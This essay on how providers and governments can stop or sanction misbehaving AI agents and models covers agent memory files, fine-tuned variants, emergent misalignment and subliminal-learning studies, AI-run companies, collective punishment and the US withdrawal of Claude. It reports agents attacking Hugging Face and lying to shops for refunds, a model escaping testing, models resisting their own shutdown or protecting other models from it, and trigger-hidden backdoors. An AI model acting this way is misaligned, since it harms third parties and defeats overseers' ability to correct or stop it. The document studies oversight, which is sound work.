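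Even so, the episode supports both sides of the argument. Anthropic changed the terms for thousands of separately owned agents with one decision, without finding any of their computers. But owners could immediately switch to other providers, and at least one of them wanted their business.

If Anthropic cut off agents for fraud, rival companies that knew about it might be less willing to serve them. But an agent would stay stopped only if every provider its owner could turn to refused. If there were five providers and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 33% of the time. No provider can stop an agent that runs on weights its owner has downloaded.

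The owner's response affects e in the earlier formula, q × c × e, where e is the share of misconduct that a sanction removes from the agents it reaches. If a share r of owners connect a new model, and a share m of the agents they restart misbehave as before, then e is 1 − r × m.

For example, suppose 1,000 agents are deviating and a provider cuts off the 900 that use its model. If half the owners reconnect their agents to a new model, 450 resume. If 80% of those misbehave again, 360 are deviating, and the cut-off has permanently stopped 540 of the original 1,000. If only 5% misbehave again, it has stopped about 877. These percentages are invented, but they show that the result depends heavily on whether the new model repeats the old one's behavior.

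### Is the restarted agent the same offender?

A restarted agent may keep the same name, email account and unfinished tasks, so the people it deals with may not notice any change. For preventing harm, it is the same offender if it keeps doing what it was stopped for. Whether it will do so depends on where the deviation came from.

Suppose an agent has been getting refunds by falsely telling shops that parcels never arrived. The model's training might have made it willing to lie whenever a task gets difficult, in which case replacing it with a more honest model may end the fraud. Or the owner might have written an instruction to get refunds by any means. Or the agent might have lied once, got a refund, and saved a note recommending the tactic. A new model that reads the instruction or the note may continue the fraud, although it could also refuse.

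An investigator with a copy of the files could separate these causes by running a new model with the old files and, separately, the old model with blank files.

| What caused the fraud | New model with old files | Old model with blank files |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Fraud stops | Fraud continues |
| The files alone | Fraud continues | Fraud stops |
| The weights and files together | Fraud stops | Fraud stops |
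| Either one was enough | Fraud continues | Fraud continues |

Real results would be harder to interpret. The new model might have a similar fault of its own and continue the fraud even if the files were harmless. The investigator should therefore try several models, and run each one many times because the same model can act differently each time.

In the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol agents used methods that the research model's agents had shared, which is some evidence that misconduct can spread from one model to another through written material. But both groups also had to pass the same test, which was another reason they behaved alike.

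Text can preserve a persona as well as a method. In 2025, some chatbot users described saving a persona as text, often with extracts from old conversations, and pasting it into another company's model to bring back a companion they had lost. OpenClaw's SOUL.md is a more organized version of the same technique.

Such accounts are good evidence that people can transfer a recognizable style, but weak evidence that a disposition to misbehave transfers with it. The users judged the resemblance themselves and hoped to find one, and those whose attempts failed had less reason to write about it. A model can also copy a companion's nicknames and jokes but make quite different decisions when it has a chance to cheat. A fairer test would give judges unlabeled replies from the original, the restored persona and an unrelated chatbot, and compare how the three behave as well as how they sound.

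Faults are easier for an overseer to find and remove when they are in files. An owner can open a text file, find the note about missing parcels and delete it, whereas nobody can read a model's weights and pick out the tendency to lie. An owner who has followed Datawhale's advice can also roll back the agent's memory by restoring the files from before it wrote the note. But each owner has to do this separately, and an owner who enjoys the refunds may not want to.

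OpenClaw's developers could help by releasing a version that warns owners about such notes. But owners could ignore the update or, because OpenClaw is open-source, remove the warning from their copies.

### Muse and Dots

OpenClaw agents are hard to sanction because their owners keep the agents' memory on their own machines, not because that memory lasts. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are also personal agents with lasting memories, but each company runs both the model and the computer where its agents normally work.

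Meta (2026) introduced Muse in September as an agent that runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, which also stores the user's data. Each user has a private machine, but it runs on Meta's infrastructure, and the agent uses Meta's model, Muse Spark. Muse had about 4 million users by early October, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). In principle, Meta could stop the model for all of them, freeze their machines and choose which model reads their agents' memories next, whereas each OpenClaw owner makes that choice alone.

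Meta also has milder options than shutting Muse down. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that all of an agent's dealings with the outside world go through a separate system called the Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Other software inspects the model's inputs and outputs. If Muse agents began lying to shops, Meta could try to block those messages while letting the agents continue their other work. Muse also uses passwords without seeing them, so an agent should have fewer credentials to leave behind than OpenAI's test agents did.

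OpenAI announced Dots on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that each dot has its own computer, starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user, and learns how they like to work. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI could therefore replace the model behind every dot without asking users to do anything.

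Dots can still leave files on their owners' machines. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes giving his dot access to his Mac and wanting it to update scripts on another Mac he uses as a server. A harmful script there would outlast the dot that wrote it.

Users can also take a hosted agent's memory elsewhere. In *I asked Meta’s Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes asking Muse for every file it could see. He received 6.8 gigabytes, including Muse's memory in plain text and files called SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md. OpenClaw uses some of the same file names, so moving a Muse agent's memory and persona to OpenClaw might not be difficult, although James didn't report trying it. The export also contained security keys, but he hadn't established whether they worked.

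Meta told TIME that it intends users to be able to export their files. If 1% of Muse's 4 million users did so, 40,000 people would have copies that Meta couldn't delete. Meta would still control the only copy of the other 99% of users' files, unless some had been saved another way.

Deleting a memory can be difficult even for the company that holds it. TIME found that when a user tells Muse to forget something, the message containing it may remain in the chat. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's memory also says that deleting a memory doesn't delete past chats. An agent that can still read the conversation might learn the same thing again, so a provider trying to remove a harmful lesson would have to search the agent's past conversations as well as its saved memories.

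A lesson learned by one Muse agent might reach others. The internal instructions TIME reviewed tell agents on different machines to "teach each other through shared lessons" after removing names and other identifying details. Meta replied that it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't share them directly between machines. If an agent discovered that lying about parcels gets refunds, the trick could spread to agents whose users had never asked for anything dishonest. Because the lessons pass through Meta, the company could at least block that lesson for every agent, which no company could do for notes that OpenClaw owners copy from one another.

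Erasing every Muse agent's memory would be a much harsher collective sanction than OpenAI's rollback of its days-old GPT-4o update, because users could lose months of plans, preferences and unfinished work. Meta could reduce this loss by freezing the memory files, removing only the harmful notes and restarting the agents.

But to do that, Meta would have to search extremely personal records. According to TIME, Muse updates its files on its users and the people they mention every hour, including their disputes and alliances. Many of those people have never used Muse. Meta has promised a version of Muse later in 2026 that encrypts everything on the machine with a key only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". That would protect users' privacy, but it would also prevent Meta from finding a harmful note. Meta could still switch off an encrypted machine, but it would have to rely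 on the user to clean up the agent's memory.

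## Fine-tuned variants and the question of which copies share a fault

Agents can differ in their weights as well as in their memories and instructions. AI companies let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples, which produces a fine-tuned variant. If a variant starts lying to people, the company has to find out where the fault came from. Many other variants probably have it too if it came from the original model, but not if one customer's training caused it.

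### How a provider makes a variant

Suppose an insurer wants a model to answer questions about claims in the insurer's style. It uploads sample questions and good answers, the provider trains the model on them, and the insurer gets a name for the fine-tuned model to use in its requests. The weights stay on the provider's servers.

The provider can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by training an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that works only on top of the original model. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, says in its documentation that training fewer weights is faster and cheaper.

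One part of the original model multiplies an input x by a grid of weights W. An adapter adds a correction, so the output becomes Wx + BAx, where A and B are much smaller grids. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If A has eight rows and B has eight columns, together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many.

An adapter holds only corrections to the original model's weights, so a provider can keep one copy of the original in a server's memory and switch adapters between requests. Deleting the original would disable every adapter built on it. But a provider can also add the corrections to the original weights and save the result as a complete model, or retrain all the weights from the start. A variant made either way would still work after the original was deleted.

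### Retiring the original

In practice, a provider's rules matter more than the mathematics. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned variants on the same schedule as the models they came from. It will retire GPT-4.1 from its API on January 14, 2027, along with customers' variants of it. Google seems to have followed the same rule in 2025. A notice that a user posted on Google Cloud's community forum lists the same end date for two Gemini 1.5 models and their fine-tuned versions.

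Microsoft's schedule from June 2026 set the original GPT-4.1's retirement for October 14, 2026, but gave customers' fine-tuned variants another year. Existing customers could even train new variants until at least April 2027. Microsoft refuses all requests for a model once it retires, but if the variants use adapters, the original weights must still be running underneath them.

Some customers may also be able to keep using the original model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rejects requests to a model after its end date unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to developers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

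These rules cover routine retirements, and OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety reasons. In an emergency, a company could presumably disable variants that would normally keep running. But variants of GPT-4.1 run at both OpenAI and Microsoft, so both companies would have to act. Under the published schedules, Microsoft's variants will run nine months longer than OpenAI's.

### Reach and accuracy

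A sanction's *accuracy* is the share of the agents it stops that have the fault. Reach does not count the innocent agents stopped. A shutdown can score very high on one measure and very low on the other.

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 agents run on the original model and the other 4,000 run on 40 variants, each fine-tuned by a different customer and used by 100 agents. In one case, the original model has a fault that 30 variants inherit, while fine-tuning happens to remove it from the other ten. In the other case, one customer's fine-tuning causes the fault.

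| What the provider withdraws | Fault in the original and 30 variants | Fault in one variant |
|---|---|---|
| The original and all variants | Reach 100%, accuracy 90% | Reach 100%, accuracy 1% |
| The original only | Reach 67%, accuracy 100% | Reach 0%, accuracy 0% |
| One faulty variant | Reach 1%, accuracy 100% | Reach 100%, accuracy 100% |

Withdrawing everything always stops the faulty agents, but in the second case it also stops 9,900 agents without the fault to catch 100 with it. Withdrawing only the original, as in Microsoft's routine retirements, misses 3,000 faulty agents in the first case and all of them in the second. To choose well, the provider needs to know how faults arise in variants and how they spread. Two experiments from 2025 help with this.

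### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a small amount of training on one subject can make a model misbehave on many others. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and gets an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the variant eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some it proposed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

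The researchers had picked these eight questions partly because they produced interesting answers. The rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

They also trained a variant on the same kind of insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That variant didn't become broadly misaligned. The model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the answers as well as how to write bad code. A provider that scanned customers' training files for insecure code would therefore find it in harmless files as well as harmful ones.

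In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a particular trigger word. The resulting variant gave misaligned answers about half the time when the trigger was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it wasn't. An investigator who didn't know the trigger would probably have found no fault in this variant.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the effect in open models from three families by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and almost all their answers were coherent. Training on insecure code had left about a third of an earlier open model's answers incoherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. It also appeared with a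 single adapter of the smallest possible kind, in which A has one row and B has one column.

These experiments used training files full of bad examples, and most customers' files are presumably much better. But a customer who prepares a file carelessly might accidentally get a variant that misbehaves on subjects far from those in the file.

The damage may be easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored a misaligned variant's good behavior by training it on a few hundred good examples. They also found that one pattern of internal activity, which they associated with disreputable characters in the model's original training text, was much stronger in misaligned variants. A provider could look for this pattern in its customers' variants before anyone complained.

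That finding also makes it less clear that the original model is free of the fault. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before the extra training, so withdrawing it because of one bad variant would have been badly targeted. But it already contained something that careless training could bring out. If ten unrelated customers' variants all went wrong in the same way, the provider would have good reason to replace the original, even if it had never misbehaved.

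### Faults that pass between relatives

A fault can also pass from one variant to another through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on about 10,000 of these lists. The fresh copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Lists from a copy with no instruction about owls had no such effect.

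The researchers then tested a more serious trait, misalignment. They took a variant that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, had it write lists of numbers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for a model trained on an ordinary model's lists.

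Traits generally didn't transfer between models with different origins. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano didn't affect a Qwen model, for example. Traits did transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had apparently trained from the same starting weights.

A toy model with two weights shows why a common origin matters. Suppose someone made the teacher by raising the original model's two weights by 1 and 2. On some prompt, each unit of the first weight raises the output by 3 and each unit of the second by 1, so the teacher's output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 higher than the original's. A student that starts from the original and learns to match this output will raise its two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. This ratio differs from the teacher's, but both weights move in the same direction as the teacher's did, even though the prompt had nothing to do with the teacher's special trait.

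Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step toward the teacher's outputs, on any prompts, never moves the student away from the teacher. If the student starts from different weights, each weight has a different function than in the teacher, so matching the outputs needn't produce similar changes.

The effect is fragile, though. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words or numbers. Leaving those places out of the training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. Ordinary customers' data, which people edit and mix with other material, may therefore transmit much less than the lists of numbers did.

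These results suggest that a provider that finds a faulty variant should test the original first, and then any other variant of that original that was trained on the faulty one's output. The provider may be able to trace these links if it keeps its customers' training files. Models with no common origin are a lower priority, unless they could have read about the misconduct, as the second model in the Hugging Face attack did.

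### Which copies share a goal

Even copies with identical weights can have different goals if their instructions differ. They may be indifferent to each other, like the twins Anna and Betty in one version of Arbel and colleagues' example, and then a penalty deters only the copy it falls on. Copies may instead share a goal, like the twins in another version, who are both satisfied if either succeeds. These twins can work around a penalty that falls on only one of them. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, or give Betty her savings before a court can seize them.

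Arbel and colleagues also imagine two copies of a Claude model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Both might be fairly content with either flight, or each might fight for its own destination. Suppose the Istanbul copy lies to an airline to get a refund, and the overseer mistakenly cuts the Copenhagen copy's budget. If the copies are rivals, the liar has lost nothing and may even benefit. If they share a goal, the penalty does some good, but the liar can make up the loss with more refunds.

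An overseer would struggle to tell these situations apart, since two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Small changes in wording may also affect what a model treats as its own shutdown. In the Palisade experiments, OpenAI's o3 resisted less when told to allow "the machine" rather than "yourself" to be shut down, though other models didn't show this difference.

A shutdown would stop both copies, whether they are rivals or partners.

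### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues want the law to deter agents as well as stop them, so they propose a new kind of registered company, the "A-corp". Identifiable people would own it, but AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, and a court could seize its assets if it broke the law.

A digital key would control each company. The AI manager that held it could give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100 or to read settings without changing them. A bank or shop would check these permissions against a public register before dealing with an agent. The law would treat anything done with the company's credentials as the company's own act, so the company couldn't avoid liability by blaming a rogue agent.

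The scheme is meant to group agents by their goals without anyone reading those goals from their weights. Agents need money and computing power for almost anything they do, so a manager has good reason to share control only with agents that want the same things. If the Istanbul copy held the key, it might let the Copenhagen copy research taxis to the airport but not buy tickets. Managers that trusted the wrong agents would lose their companies' money, and those companies would fail. In theory, each surviving company would act like a single agent with something to lose.

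However, a company with little money has little to lose. Suppose a fraud would bring in $1,000 and the courts catch one fraud in ten. A $20,000 penalty gives an expected loss of $2,000, which is enough to deter a company that can pay it. If the company has only $5,000, the expected loss is $500, so the fraud is worthwhile. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue a company's owners personally if the owners had put too little money into it.

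The owners could also weaken the incentive by taking the profits. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might withdraw the company's assets, but they suggest that owners of successful companies might let the AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

One worry about the proposal is that an AI might behave well until it was rich enough to do serious harm, and having a company would help it get rich. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that authorities can monitor and confiscate what a registered company owns. They also expect other AI-run companies to oppose a rogue one because those companies benefit from legal order. Their reply is reasonable for fraud and broken contracts, but seizing assets after a catastrophe would be too late.

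Another worry is that these companies could end up controlling much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits from automation will go somewhere, quite possibly to a few AI developers, and that governments could tax AI-run companies and redistribute the money. That might deal with inequality, but only if people keep enough political power to set the taxes.

Enforcement could also be swamped. If 100,000 AI-run companies had managers that ran on the same faulty model, they might all commit the same fraud, and the courts would have to deal with them one at a time. The model's developer could stop all those managers with one decision, but that would also stop the managers of honest companies.

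### Identities that cost almost nothing to replace

A penalty attached to an identity fails if the offender can cheaply get a new identity. According to Arbel and colleagues, starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company. Suppose a shop fines an agent's account $500 for fraud, but the account is empty and a new one costs $2. The agent, or its owner, will abandon the old account and lose only the $2 needed to replace it.

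Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that society needs a stable way to identify an AI agent before it can hold the agent responsible. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then does harm, there may be nobody to sue. They compare the agent to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court might similarly seize the agent's money or "arrest" its core software.

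A court can arrest a ship because there is only one of it. But if an AI agent has saved its files elsewhere, arresting one copy may achieve little. Arbel and colleagues hope that registration would help by making new identities more expensive. They want it to be compulsory, partly because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials beforehand. But unregistered agents could still start again under new names.

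These difficulties are a reason to act on the model. Opening a thousand new accounts doesn't help an agent if its provider stops running the weights it depends on, and training a comparable model from scratch costs far more than opening an account. The agent's owner might be able to connect its saved memory to another company's model, but that company can then act too.

Variants partly undermine this advantage, because they are much cheaper to make than new models. If a provider removes a harmful variant, the customer can upload the same training file and make another, unless the provider also blocks the customer or the file. OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning for other reasons. It has already stopped offering it to new customers, and existing customers won't be able to train new variants this way after January 6, 2027.

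### Punishing the innocent with the guilty

Acting on the model often means stopping innocent copies too. People face a similar choice when they know someone in a group is guilty but not who. In 1999, DNA from a rape in Michigan pointed to identical twin brothers. Dillbary and Miceli report in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* that nobody could establish which twin was guilty, and both remained free. In 2017, by contrast, police arrested more than 200 people during protests at President Donald Trump's inauguration, although only a handful had smashed windows. Prosecutors eventually dropped all the remaining charges.

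Dillbary and Miceli's economic model shows why collective punishment tempts authorities. Suppose one of 200 protesters breaks a $500 window. The authority could fine all 200 people $500 each, fine 50 random people $2,000 each, or fine one random person $100,000. In every case, each potential offender faces an expected fine of $500 before the crime, and the authority spends nothing on an investigation. If nobody can pay more than $2,000, the authority has to fine at least 50 people to keep the expected fine at $500.

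Collective punishment falls mostly on innocent people. If there is a 70% chance that a group of ten includes the offender, punishing all ten means punishing 9.3 innocent people on average. Dillbary and Miceli don't recommend this. They argue that authorities use collective measures too readily because they discount or ignore the harm to the innocent. An AI provider may instead act too late, because it loses money when it cuts off innocent customers.

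Collective punishment can also fail to deter. If everyone is punished whenever anyone offends, people who expect somebody else to offend gain nothing by obeying. Dillbary and Miceli mention that wrongful punishment can make obeying the law less worthwhile, but they ignore the effect because it is probably remote for most people, though it would not be for copies of a model that is shut down whenever one of them deviates.

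Suppose a model has 1,000 copies with separate goals, and each copy thinks every other copy has a 0.5% chance of deviating. The chance that the other 999 all behave is less than 1%. A copy that obeys will almost certainly be shut down anyway, so the threat of collective shutdown gives it hardly any reason to obey. With only ten copies, the chance that the other nine behave is about 96%, and the threat keeps most of its deterrent effect.

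The earlier model of the switch counted the whole loss of 5 against an offender. That is correct only if obedient copies keep running, or if all the copies decide alike, so that each one's choice is in effect the choice of all. A developer that wants to deter separate agents should therefore spare the copies that obeyed when it can, because this is both fairer and a better deterrent.

Threatening a whole group can also work by giving its members a reason to watch one another. Dillbary and Miceli mention Grameen Bank, which lends to small groups of villagers who guarantee one another's loans. The villagers have information the bank lacks about which neighbors are likely to repay. Copies of a model might similarly report misconduct to avoid a shared shutdown, but hardly any of the agents in OpenAI's July incident considered alerting a human. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg,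 2026) reports that models have also acted to protect other models from shutdown, which matters if a developer relies on AI systems to carry out the sanction.

A provider can reduce the harm to innocent copies because it can reverse a shutdown. In the earlier example with 40 variants, it could pause everything, test the original and each variant, and restore those that seemed sound. If each test took two hours and staff could run ten at a time, they would finish all 41 in ten hours. Innocent customers would lose up to ten hours of service, which would harm them much less than losing their variants for good.

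The tests might still miss a fault that appears only in response to a trigger word. The provider could first restore the variants with the least worrying training files and watch them closely, while keeping variants closely related to the faulty one offline for longer. If the harm was minor and the evidence already pointed to one customer's training, the provider could skip the general pause and withdraw only that customer's variant.

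## When a government orders a model withdrawn

If a provider is slow to withdraw a faulty model, a government may want to force the withdrawal. The European Union has had the legal power to do so since August 2026 but doesn't appear to have used it. The US government ordered its own agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude in 2026, but because of a contract dispute, not anything the model had done. The military took more than seven months to finish removing it.

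### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models, which people use for many different tasks. *Article 93*, in the official text from the AI Act Service Desk, lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask the provider to meet the Act's basic duties, such as documenting the model, or to reduce a systemic risk (roughly, a danger of large-scale harm in the EU) if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

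The article sets no separate test for a withdrawal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal as the most extreme response to a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk. The article refers to requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine, which can reach 3% of yearly sales according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

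Elsewhere, the Act distinguishes a withdrawal, which stops a product from reaching new customers, from a recall, which takes it back or disables it for customers who already have it. The difference is small for a model on its developer's servers, because the developer does both when it stops answering requests. If people can download the model, the developer could take down the download page but couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded.

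The Commission would normally gather evidence first. Its AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case without a withdrawal.

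The Act also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 rules on product enforcement, according to a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Under those rules, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to respond before issuing an order, except in urgent cases. Ten working days would be too slow for an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about three days.

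An order under Article 93 would apply to the model, so one decision would cover every copy offered in the EU. The Commission wouldn't have to show which copies had done harm. But its authority ends at the EU's borders, and the article applies only to providers. A developer that sells its model through Amazon or Google would presumably have to get those companies to stop too.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It sent questions to OpenAI about the July attack and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

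Any investigation would face a legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. Stanciuc's article gives the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Even if that view prevails, a market withdrawal would not affect a model that was never on the market, such as the research model behind most of the July attack.

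### The shutdown switch in California's SB 1047

An order to withdraw a model works only if the provider can carry it out. SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers, before training one of the largest models, to be able to shut it down promptly, along with every variant they controlled. The requirement did not cover copies that other people ran on their own machines.

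The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to be able to switch off their customers' models. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### The US order to stop using Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out how each side explained its position.

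Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government replied that the military, not a private company, should decide how to use its tools within the law. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the Pentagon, also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation.

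Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

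Two federal courts have reached different conclusions, partly because the government relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders on March 26. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Her rulings left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

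According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

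### How quickly the agencies stopped

Whoever was right about the contract, the order showed how long organizations take to give up a model they use.

| Organization | When it stopped using Claude | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | February 27 | 0 |
| Treasury Department | By the end of the next week | About 7 |
| Pentagon, about 90% of classified work | By September 10 | 195 |
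| Pentagon as a whole | By about October 5 | 220 |

Some civilian agencies only needed to block access. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for other agencies, suspended every Anthropic model on it the same day. The Department of Health and Human Services apparently decided to disable Claude before finding out what depended on it. It announced the decision, then told staff on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

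Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said on March 17 that it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products used in military operations in Iran. Scientific American explains that staff have to remove each connection to the model separately, and that any replacement needs security approval before it can run on a classified system. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Operators who have spent months getting used to Claude's characteristic mistakes also have to learn those of a new model.

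By September 10, Michael estimated that about 90% of classified work had moved, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, according to the Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The same report, citing the BBC, says the news that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products came on October 5.

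These 220 days are the time the Pentagon took to replace Claude without losing the service. The Pentagon could have blocked the model on the first day, as the personnel office did, if it had been willing to do without Claude during a war. The court cases may also have affected the pace.

### Copies that Anthropic couldn't switch off

Much of the government's use of Claude came through other companies. The Pentagon got a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's cloud partners. Claude was also part of Maven, a system the software company Palantir runs for the military to analyze intelligence and identify targets.

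McNamee reported that defense technology companies were dropping Claude while the military still relied on it in Iran. Another company, which had a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These contractors could lose government business by keeping Claude, and that threat explains how quickly they switched as much as the ease of switching does.

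Trade associations told the California court that their members didn't know what to do about products that already contained work done with Anthropic's models. If Claude had helped write a contractor's software, blocking access to Claude wouldn't remove that code, though the contractor could check or rewrite it.

Anthropic couldn't have stopped the copies on the Pentagon's systems. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Anthropic also couldn't see what the military asked the model to do. If these copies had misbehaved, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the Pentagon or a contractor, and only they could have stopped the copies.

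A military customer has good reason to want copies of a model that the supplier can't turn off in wartime. The shutdown requirement in SB 1047 wouldn't have applied to such copies, because it covered only those that the developer controlled.

### How dependence protects a model

The Pentagon held back from blocking Claude because it needed the model, as the French generals of 1917 needed their mutinous soldiers. The number of copies didn't overwhelm enforcement, since US agencies could block the model with a few instructions, and some did so within hours.

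Having many users can therefore protect an AI system, because each person who relies on it makes withdrawal more disruptive. But the number of users is only a rough guide to this protection. A million people who could switch to a rival chatbot the same afternoon may protect a model less than a handful of military systems that depend on it and have no approved replacement.

A government can depend on a model so strongly that it may use its power to keep the model running, even against the developer's wishes. Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to national security and, in the same announcement, required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. A few days earlier, he had threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

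In April, while the Pentagon was replacing Claude, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding weaknesses in software. Lin's March ruling had suspended the government-wide ban, so the agencies weren't necessarily breaching it. Their use of Mythos suggests that agencies find it hard to do without a model that has abilities its rivals lack.

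The Pentagon's dependence on Claude delayed the model's removal by seven months but didn't prevent it. The government could accept a long phase-out because it objected to what Anthropic might do in the future. If Claude had been sabotaging military systems in March, leaving it in place until October would have made little sense, and the Pentagon would have had to choose between tolerating the sabotage and suddenly losing the service.

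### Making a model easier to give up

Losing a model disrupts customers less when they can replace it. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). It now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and models with downloadable weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Developers who build applications on Palantir's software choose which model to use.

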